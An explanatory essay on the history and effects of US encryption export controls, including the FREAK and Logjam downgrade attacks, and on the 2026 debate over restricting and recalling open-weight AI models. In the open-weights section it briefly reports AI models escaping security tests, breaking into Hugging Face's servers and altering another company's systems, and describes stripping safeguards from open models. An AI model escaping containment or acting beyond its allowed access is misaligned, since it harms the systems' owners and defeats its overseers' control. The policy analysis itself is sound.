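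Exporters still faced limits on selling to embargoed countries, and on selling foreign governments non-retail products such as equipment for protecting large communications networks. According to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*, they also still needed licences for specialised code-breaking tools and for programs with an open slot into which a foreign buyer could insert encryption, and some had to file reports after a sale.

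### Why the government gave way

The industry's main argument against the controls was foreign competition. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers with longer keys than DES. The survey found foreign products about as good as American ones on average, although Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, had paid for part of the work.

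The number of products is weak evidence of how secure they were. The National Research Council had read the brochures and manuals collected for an earlier round of the same survey. The survey's staff had obtained copies of fewer than 10% of the products. One British program accepted a single-character password, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" that the seller knew. The council had no reason to think specialised American products were any better. More important for the controls, the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. By the mid-1990s, careful foreign buyers had many encryption products to choose from, but people who just wanted a word processor or a browser had few options with encryption built in.

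Figures for lost sales varied widely. For 1993, one trade association cited $160 million in known losses, while another put $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue at risk. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected in 1998 that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, as Kehl and colleagues report. The National Research Council had been unable to estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A foreign bank that expected trouble with export licences might never invite an American company to bid, so nobody would record a lost sale. The council's lowest plausible figure for the market was a few hundred million dollars a year, and it expected the market to grow.

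German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and the German company Brokat sold it to them. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's finding that within about four years Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. By then, encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue. The controls had given Brokat a way into a much larger business, which was what American companies feared most.

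Online shopping and banking made this a problem for Congress. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most of the controls, gained 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a clear majority. In 1999 it passed all five committees that had to consider it and was headed for a vote of the full House. Before that vote, the White House announced a similar change of its own, which let the administration keep the power to write the rules.

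The new rule also let the government ask a court to declare Daniel Bernstein's case moot. Bernstein, a graduate student, had sued for the right to publish encryption code. The government avoided the risk that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code. Diffie and Landau add two other motives: the armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which needed decent encryption, and Vice President Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign.

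Pressure from Congress best explains the timing, because the announcement came just as the bill was about to reach the House floor. Foreign products and the growth of online commerce explain why so many members supported the bill. The court cases probably did more to shape the new rules for source code than to end the wider policy, since most of the affected products were commercial programs with secret code.

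### Whether the controls failed

Many accounts describe the controls as a failure. Foley uses the word in the title of an essay on American encryption regulation, and the Economic Strategy Institute found no discernible effect on national security. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, nevertheless write that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. These writers disagree partly because they judge the controls by their effects on different users.

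The controls did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption. Major powers designed their own. Foreign companies could build products around DES because the American government had published it, as Foley notes, and anyone with an internet connection and some patience could install PGP. American companies could also get around the rules legally, for example by selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which could then add it. Encryption products were still available from abroad in 2016, when *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier 2016) found at least 865 products from 55 countries. Two thirds of the organisations selling them were outside the United States.

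The export controls weakened the encryption that ordinary Americans used, although no law limited what they could use within the United States. Netscape offered its browser as a free download with 40-bit encryption and sold a boxed version in the United States and Canada that could use 128 bits. Most Americans used the weaker version because downloading it was so much more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 to every country with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it, but the National Research Council expected that many wouldn't.

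Companies had commercial reasons to sell everyone the weak version. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second version cost little to write but a good deal to market and support, and offering it showed foreign customers that they were getting something worse. The FBI told the council in 1995 that export controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption products sold within the United States. The government had never persuaded Congress to limit encryption at home, and had barely tried, but the export rules had some of the same effect.

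Some of the delay would have happened without the controls, though it is harder to tell how much. The council judged that the controls had slowed the use of cryptography worldwide to a "nontrivial" degree, because American companies dominated mass-market software and foreign ones had not filled the gap. But it also noted that few Americans used encryption even where nothing stopped them, and attributed this to some mixture of the controls and a lack of interest in security. Even after the rules had changed, Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as minuscule.

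The controls can have affected web browsers for five years at most, from Netscape's first encryption protocol in 1995 to the rule of January 2000. During that time, intelligence agencies could keep reading traffic that might otherwise have been encrypted and prepare for the day it was. What they gained is secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the lost sales. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in 2001 that encryption controls "can be very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. It was defending its own rules, but its reason matches the council's explanation of why the earlier ones had worked. The controls depended on foreigners wanting American software more than they wanted strong encryption, and Brokat's customers had already shown that this would not last.

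The export controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreign governments, security-conscious companies and people willing to install PGP. But for several years they did weaken the encryption of the much larger number of people who used whatever came with their browser or operating system, including in the United States, where the rules weren't supposed to apply.

### FREAK and Logjam

Weak encryption stayed in use long after the rules that required it had ended. Web browsers and servers protect their connections with a standard called Transport Layer Security (TLS). Its first version, from 1999, included several deliberately weakened modes so that American companies could export products that used it. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) explains that developers were supposed to stop using these modes under the next version, but mainstream software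 still supported them so that old and new programs could connect. Supporting them should have been harmless, because a browser and a server are meant to choose the strongest mode they share.

In March 2015 the same researchers revealed an attack called FREAK, which got around that choice:

1. A browser asks a website for a normal, strong connection.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, changes the request so that it asks for the export mode.
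3. A server that still supports this mode replies with a 512-bit public key, the maximum that the State Department had allowed in 1992.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the key although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, which by 2015 took a matter of hours, and can then read what the user sends, including passwords.

Many servers used the same 512-bit key for long periods, so an attacker could factor it in advance. The bug affected browsers on Android and Apple devices.

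Researchers announced a similar attack, Logjam, that May. It forced connections down to export-grade keys in another method of key exchange, and it exploited a flaw in TLS itself, so it didn't depend on a browser bug. According to the cryptographer Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, 10% of popular websites were vulnerable to FREAK and 8% to Logjam. A third attack that relied on export-grade encryption, DROWN, affected 25% in March 2016. The export mode behind FREAK was more common on smaller sites. In March 2015, 37% of all web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still offered it, including the NSA's own website. That share fell to 6.5% after FREAK was announced.

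These figures are shares of sites that an attacker could have exploited, and they don't measure how many people lost anything. The attacker also had to be on the network between the user and the site. Kehl and colleagues call FREAK and Logjam a direct result of splitting encryption into domestic and export grades. David Adrian, one of the researchers behind Logjam, argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the regulations weakened the design of the protocols enough to harm people using modern encryption. Programmers and website operators share the blame because they had 15 years to remove the old modes, but those modes would not have existed if the government had not asked for 512-bit keys.

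## Three views on restricting open weights

The political fight over encryption largely ended in 2000, but the one over open weights reached a critical point in July 2026. Kristian Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts the events. On July 16, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its closed models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. On July 22, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling a closed American model. Reports soon followed that officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

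Some people argue that restrictions on open weights would fail and do harm. Others argue that nobody should publish the most capable weights without an independent review. A third group would leave published files alone and act on the chips, hosts, buyers and defences around them. Several people combine parts of these positions, and almost nobody publicly supports banning open-weight models altogether.

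### Restrictions would fail and do harm

On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the company's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urges Washington not to restrict open models. Twenty-five companies and groups signed it at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. By August 3, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

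Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories argue that open weights could do the same for AI. A start-up or a university can build on a strong model without training one itself or paying the highest prices for every task. Competition between developers keeps those prices down. A company that runs a model on its own machines also controls its own data, and no supplier can lock it in.

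They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the file and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that a large community of outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to widen access to compute, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They don't explain what would make a restriction timely, so a company could sign and still favour limits on a later, more dangerous model.

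The letter is mostly about the benefits of open weights. Other writers argue that a restriction wouldn't work. According to Just Security, export controls on open models would probably be "porous and ineffective". In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, doubts that anyone can effectively ban a digital product, especially from people who mean harm. He adds that a ban within the United States would leave American companies with models that refuse many cybersecurity tasks, while attackers abroad probed American networks with Chinese models that don't refuse them.

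*America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, makes the same point by comparing closed models that refuse security work to the Clipper chip, and open-weight models to the strong encryption that anyone could get. It argues, as Senator Leahy did in 1994, that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen the chip, so escrow would have weakened only the people who accepted it. Coin Center calls safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire". Its example is Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in after closed models had refused to help.

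Coin Center accepts that powerful general-purpose technologies will help criminals as well as dissidents. It bets that concentrated power is more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates", and it would punish bad conduct instead of controlling everyone's tools. That bet is easier to accept for fraud or ordinary hacking than for an engineered disease, where punishment would come too late to help most of the victims.

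Another argument against restrictions is that limiting American developers would let Chinese ones take the lead. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, cited Kimi K3 as a reason not to regulate American companies. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block advanced models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) interprets Sacks's post as a reply to that proposal. On that reading, his point was that while American companies waited for approval, Chinese ones would keep publishing models that no American agency could block.

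Foreign customers have their own reasons to prefer models they can download over models they can use only through a provider's service. At the Group of Seven (G7) summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, American AI companies would suffer, as would the economies that depend on them. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* connects his warning to the order that had just cut off Anthropic's newest models. Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that businesses in any country could download and run. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

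The timing was probably luck, since developers take months to prepare a model. The order also applied to closed models, so it is better evidence of how foreigners feel about depending on American services than of what a limit on open weights would do. Still, the order gave them a good reason to want a model that nobody can switch off. If American developers couldn't publish one, Chinese developers would be the obvious source.

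### The most capable weights need review before release

Zvi Mowshowitz answered the letter in *AI #179 Part 2*, a late July issue of his newsletter, under the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He argues that anyone with the weights can remove a model's restrictions and that nobody can take the weights back, so once models are capable enough, publishing one gives everybody on the internet a system that will do whatever they ask. He expects that people would then either lose control of AI or keep it only through heavy surveillance, at worst under an authoritarian government. He writes that withholding the model would have left everyone "a lot more free".

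Coin Center also argues from liberty, but it worries about the controls a government might put on publishing, whereas Mowshowitz worries about those a frightened government would put on everybody after a disaster.

Mowshowitz doesn't say exactly what level of capability is too high, and he admits that the threshold has turned out to be higher than he expected. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, he estimated in *On Kimi K3* that there was a 10% chance people would regret the release and about a 2% chance it would prove a serious mistake. He worried more about an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which he thought would probably arrive within a year. By then, he argued, either defenders would have fixed enough software flaws or people would have to live with the damage.

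Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with open-source software mostly fails. Programmers can read source code and find a bug, but a large model's weights are trillions of numbers that nobody can read that way. He would rather let researchers examine a model's inner workings on the developer's machines. The weights might still leak, but he considers this arrangement safer than giving many people download links, as Meta did with its first Llama model, whose weights leaked.

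Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a milder view. In a statement that Anthropic published in July, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning open models as a category. He says that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it behaves as its developers intend (alignment). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

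Amodei disagrees with the letter's signatories about who gains from wide access. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. He would use testing to determine whether open release adds to the risk. He also accepts that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

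The Trump administration had begun a voluntary safety review of AI models, but by August the review apparently excluded open-weight ones. Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to this exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet by mistake during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less strictly when more people will be able to run it.

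Critics of such a review reply that users can strip out a model's safeguards in minutes, so the government would be testing a version that criminals never run. Stephen Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards in closed models, for example by distilling or fine-tuning the models, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right that developers should build them in, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because reviewers would have to test an open model with its safeguards removed to learn what a criminal could do with it.

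MacCarthy would ban models that fail the review. He compares the ban to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. He would enforce it through download sites and the big cloud companies, which are subject to American law. He expects a ban to push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as anything else there.

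MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach companies and customers abroad. He proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. He argues that China would have a reason to cooperate if the United States made its safety rules a condition of selling to Americans, and that exempting open models gives up that leverage.

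### Leave the files alone and act on what surrounds them

People who hold this view accept that published files will spread. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Joe Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after the files have spread, but only "at the right chokepoints". *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open weights would look like, whether a government could carry one out, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. It calls governing these models a balancing act.

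Amodei would start with chips, arguing that China makes too few of its own to build more powerful models than the United States can. He would end sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and on large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. His main aim is to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority, and he thinks whether they publish their weights is irrelevant to that. But restricting chips would also make it harder to train dangerous models outside the reach of American law.

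Stout would put more responsibility on the companies that sell access to closed models. Economists would call them the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, because they can see who opens accounts, how they pay, whether they hide their location and what they ask, long before a regulator could. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout treats operations like this as a failure of the seller's security. Restricting open models instead would protect closed developers from competition and give them less reason to fix their own systems.

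Stout is much less hopeful about export controls on chips. He thinks they have worked mainly as "expensive speed bumps" that push Chinese companies to replace American suppliers, though he still wants the government to monitor the physical infrastructure. The better security he proposes at Anthropic might make the next Chinese model weaker, but it would not restrict Kimi K3, which people have already downloaded.

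A government could also influence which models large companies use without restricting the model files. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, predicted in July that the administration would discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. He said federal agencies could warn of possible hidden flaws, and banks and other regulated companies would then avoid the models even if the evidence was weak. He thought the government would try not to scare big cloud companies out of hosting these models, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

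The remaining proposals are about preparing for what open models will be able to do. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that governments should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. Lambert similarly calls the lag between closed and open models a "natural buffer". He wants the government to use it to improve its ability to test models, study new risks and strengthen the systems that attackers would target. He fears that strict rules on open weights would persuade people that this work is no longer needed, even though the rules would only slightly delay the spread of dangerous capabilities.

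Open models can be part of that preparation. Stout argues that billions of devices need protection and that a $200-a-month subscription can't provide it, but that a local model could cheaply check for fraudulent e-mails or signs of a break-in. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, also combines openness with rules on how people use models and public spending on resilience.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about superintelligent AI, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* why he would wait before restricting open weights. He thinks people should put political effort into preventing a danger only if it would be too late to act after the first small disaster. He doesn't think this is true of criminal hacking, which might cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments would react long before the internet collapsed. Biological attacks frighten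 him more, but he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks even a small AI-assisted attack would probably lead to a ban.

Alexander admits that AI might improve so fast, and such attacks might be so rare, that no small attack would come first as a warning. Amodei's plan to test models before release is partly a way to avoid relying on one.

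### Dean Ball's economic objection

Ball also made an economic argument that doesn't depend on whether open models are dangerous. He thought Kimi K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous, but he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress at the frontier. If a free model arrives a few months after a closed one, the closed developer can't charge as much and investors have less reason to fund the next model. Ball thought one probable result was "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public service, and he called this a dystopia. He wrote that when he was in government, people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away.

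Lambert thinks Ball is right about the economics and welcomes the result, because lower profits would slow the development of the most powerful models, spread influence beyond a few companies and give society more time to adapt. Stout and Coin Center reject the second step. Stout points out that private companies have long supplied free software such as Linux, which became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. When one layer of an industry becomes cheap, profits tend to move to another. Coin Center adds that the internet received enormous investment in cables and data centres even though its basic protocols were open.

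Stout also accuses Ball of contradicting himself, because the most advanced models can't be both very valuable and not worth investing in. But a product can be worth a great deal to customers and still be a poor investment if rivals can copy it within months, which is why patents on medicines exist. Linux shows that free software can support profitable businesses, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay billions of dollars for the next training run if the result would soon have a free rival. Coin Center's answer is that companies that profit from AI in other ways would fund it. Their willingness to do so probably depends on how many months of advantage they would get for the money.

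The dispute is not about banning open models. Ball dismissed talk of a ban and said he might personally accept the publication of models as risky as Kimi K3. In a later post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that AI was nearing the point where publishing the most advanced weights would be too dangerous to national security, though he did not think it had reached that point.

### Commercial interests

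Most of the companies in this debate stand to gain from the policy they prefer. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. CNA reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had argued open models would help control AI costs. When a model becomes cheaper, customers have more to spend on the chips, cloud services and software that go with it. Mowshowitz describes the signatories as businesses trying to make other companies' products cheap while protecting their own.

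Closed developers have the opposite interest. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported on the day of the letter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed it and would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three still depend on. Mowshowitz thinks the two signatures mean little because signing had no downside for the companies. Amodei acknowledges that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but says that has never been his goal. The testing he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's own models, though a large company can afford it more easily than a small one.

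The individual writers have interests as well. Ball works for OpenAI. Lambert used to develop open models, and his publication, Interconnects, signed the letter. Chinese developers also profit from openness, since they can give away the weights and sell the services around them. Lawfare compares their approach to China's earlier expansion in telecommunications, with open weights in place of subsidised equipment. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, especially about costs and dangers, but they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

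### Where the views part

Everyone in this debate accepts that a developer can't recall weights after publishing them, but they disagree about whether a government could still make the weights much harder to get. MacCarthy thinks pressure on download sites and cloud companies would be enough to deter ordinary users. Tony Peng, an AI reporter he quotes, thinks copies would spread worldwide within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. They may both be right, because the pressure MacCarthy describes could deter ordinary users without stopping the determined ones Peng has in mind.

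They also disagree about whether safeguards can last. Mowshowitz thinks nothing can make an advanced open model safe. Amodei sees promise in new training methods, including some Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio. A safeguard that survived fine-tuning would remove one of the main reasons for withholding weights.

The amount of risk that open weights add is harder to settle, because it depends on what attackers and defenders could already do with other tools. The letter's signatories expect openness to help defenders, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. Lambert suspects that even an open release of Mythos would have done relatively little harm. The answer could be different for disease than for software, which defenders can repair in days.

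Lambert expects restrictions to bring only a slight delay. Even a few months could be worth having, but mainly if defenders used them to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Those who favor measures other than restricting open weights disagree about which to use. Amodei relies on chip controls, which Stout thinks are already failing.

The law could rule out some of these plans whatever their merits. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech anyway.

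Coin Center sees open AI and strong encryption as parts of the same fight over whether lawful technology can exist without a point where the government can take control. The comparison is strongest on enforcement, because both a cipher and a set of weights are files that anyone can copy. The dangers are less obviously similar. Encryption can hide a criminal's plans, but Mowshowitz and Amodei fear that an advanced model could help make the plans and carry them out.

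## What happens when someone tries to withdraw released weights

Developers and hosting sites have tried several times since 2023 to withdraw leaked or published weights. Copies survived in all four of the best-documented cases. Those cases made the news because people wanted the models, and a model that nobody had downloaded could disappear unnoticed when its web page was taken down. The claim that nobody can recall released weights has held up so far for popular models.

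### How copies spread

Most copies start at a download site such as Hugging Face. If a developer deletes a model there, the site stops offering the files, but people who already have them keep them. Many people have a copy without having chosen to keep one, because the usual software for running models saves the files to disk to avoid downloading them twice. Downloading is also quick. At one gigabit per second, a 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes about two minutes, and Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes take about three hours.

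Anyone who has the files can create a mirror by uploading them again from another account or to another site. They can also share them peer to peer, usually with BitTorrent, which cuts a file into small pieces and lets each person who downloads a piece pass it on to others. To find people who have the file, a user needs only a short code calculated from its contents. A website that lists the code can remove it, but the code is short enough to send in a text message, and no single company stores the file.

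Derived models are harder to track, because a search for exact copies of the original will miss them. An order to remove a model would also have to define how much a derived model must differ from the original before it counts as a different model.

A recall fails if even one person keeps a copy and is willing to share it. Suppose 1,000 people have the file and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is:

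0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

On average, ten copies would remain.

### Attempts to take models back

In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. On March 3 someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that various torrents for downloading the model soon appeared, and that someone had proposed adding one to Meta's own GitHub page.

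Meta tried to control the spread with takedown requests, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. In a copyright notice sent on its behalf on March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to cut off llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, including the original project and other users' copies, but this did not affect the torrents. In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta had assessed the risks. They described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). The next month, Meta itself published the weights of the model's successor, Llama 2.

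Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024, when its researchers deleted a model called WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it. They explained on Hugging Face that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, and they promised to release the model again after finishing the test. People had already downloaded it and put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. By April 26, the GitHub user ethanc8 was keeping a public list of copies, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024).

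Companies kept running WizardLM-2 as well. OctoAI, a hosting company, had put the model online just before Microsoft withdrew it (*Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*). OctoAI left it up and ran its own toxicity test. Another host, DeepInfra, was still offering the smaller version in April 2026, two years after the withdrawal (*WizardLM-2-7B*).

In August 2024, Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, after the model had been available for almost two years. Researchers at Stanford had found that its training data included images of child sexual abuse, and one of them, David Thiel, called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce such images. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.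 In IEEE Spectrum, two safety experts who had been pressing companies about the model called the removal a "major triumph" and said they suspected their questions had prompted it.

Within about ten days of Runway removing the model, a volunteer account put up a copy on the same site. The download counter on that copy, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, read 3.77 million in April 2025 and 2.36 million by November. These counters normally cover the previous month. They show that programs were still downloading the model in large numbers more than a year after Runway removed it, though not how many people were downloading it.

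In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Other users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The notice gave them time to save a whole collection, though people also saved the model that Microsoft withdrew without notice.

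Governments have blocked an app without restricting the model behind it. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and in February South Korea suspended new downloads of its app for about two months. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, and people in both countries could still download them from Hugging Face. The regulators were worried about data reaching DeepSeek's servers, and a copy running on a user's computer sends nothing there. These blocks are therefore weak evidence about whether a country could block the weights if it tried.

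In mid-2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met with AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly only future ones. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that if the limits covered published models, withdrawing them would have no practical effect because copies would remain online. He adds that companies might still remove the models from their main pages to comply formally.

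Closed models are easier to restrict after release. Soon after the June order against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let the US government approve every customer for its new GPT-5.6 model, as Dawn reported.

### What withdrawal can achieve

Withdrawing a model removes the easiest way to get it. One person who wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 found only an error page and asked for help in the Hugging Face forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Someone replied with a link to a copy. Someone unwilling to ask might have given up or chosen a newer model. Nobody seems to have measured how many people give up, and the number probably depends on how good the alternatives are. The account ZXC172, which posted an archive copy, describes the model in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* as several major generations out of date.

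After a withdrawal, the developer also stops fixing faults and vouching for the files, and users may have no trusted original to check copies against. The list of WizardLM-2 mirrors included a warning that its compiler had not checked whether the copies matched the original models. This loss of support makes the model less attractive to cautious companies, but it also exposes less cautious users to tampered copies.

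Companies have most reason to stop hosting a model when keeping it could get them into legal trouble. GitHub acted on Meta's copyright notice about LLaMA, but OctoAI and DeepInfra offered WizardLM-2 even after Microsoft deleted its own page for the model. Whether a developer can send a copyright notice depends partly on the licence. Meta had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA. The Apache 2.0 licence grants its permissions irrevocably, so a developer that uses it and later changes its mind can stop distributing the model but generally can't forbid others to distribute it.

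A legal ban like the one MacCarthy proposes could therefore remove more copies from large hosts than these voluntary withdrawals did. It would have much less effect on copies shared by torrent or kept on private disks unless it also made possession a crime.

### Criminal bans on a class of model

Britain has made possession a crime for one narrow class of model. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it can cover a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

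People charged with possession or supply have a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what they had and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who was sent the tool without asking for it also has a defence to possession if they can prove that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting company commits no offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. That would give a site like Hugging Face a strong reason to act on a report. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies when they act abroad.

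The offence covers only tools that someone made or adapted to produce illegal images, not every tool that can produce them. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Offenders typically fine-tune an ordinary image generator on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found one web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. On this reading of the offence, a person who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images would commit it, while someone who kept the original model to draw landscapes would not.

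A ban like this also needs exceptions for people who study the tools. Under existing law, developers couldn't safely test whether their models would produce abuse images, because producing one was a crime. The government announced that it would let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025).

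The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but ministers decide when most of it comes into force. Only some provisions took effect on June 29, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. In late August the official text still marked the offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, so nobody could have committed it by then.

Police can already prosecute people for the images. In June 2026 a man in Kent pleaded guilty to creating sexual images of real people without their consent and to possessing indecent images of a child, according to UKNIP's *Strood Man First in Kent Convicted for Creating AI Deepfake Sex Images* (2026). He had uploaded photographs from social media to AI platforms. Police found out because he had an earlier conviction and a court order allowed them to monitor his phone. Someone with no record who ran a local model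 would be much harder to find.

It is too early to judge whether the new offence will reduce harm. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Making and possessing these images were illegal in Britain throughout that time. The increase shows that the ban did not stop people making them, but there might have been many more without it. The figures also depend on where the IWF looked.

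In the same Act, Parliament made it an offence to make or supply "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of people, but not to possess them, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. A law on open-weight models could make the same distinction, which would put pressure on publishers and hosts without requiring police to search for private copies.

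American law may allow possession bans in fewer cases. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated child abuse images that show no real person and never leave the home. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) calls the ruling narrow and notes that the judge invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it. The case concerned images, so it doesn't decide whether the government could ban possession of a model.

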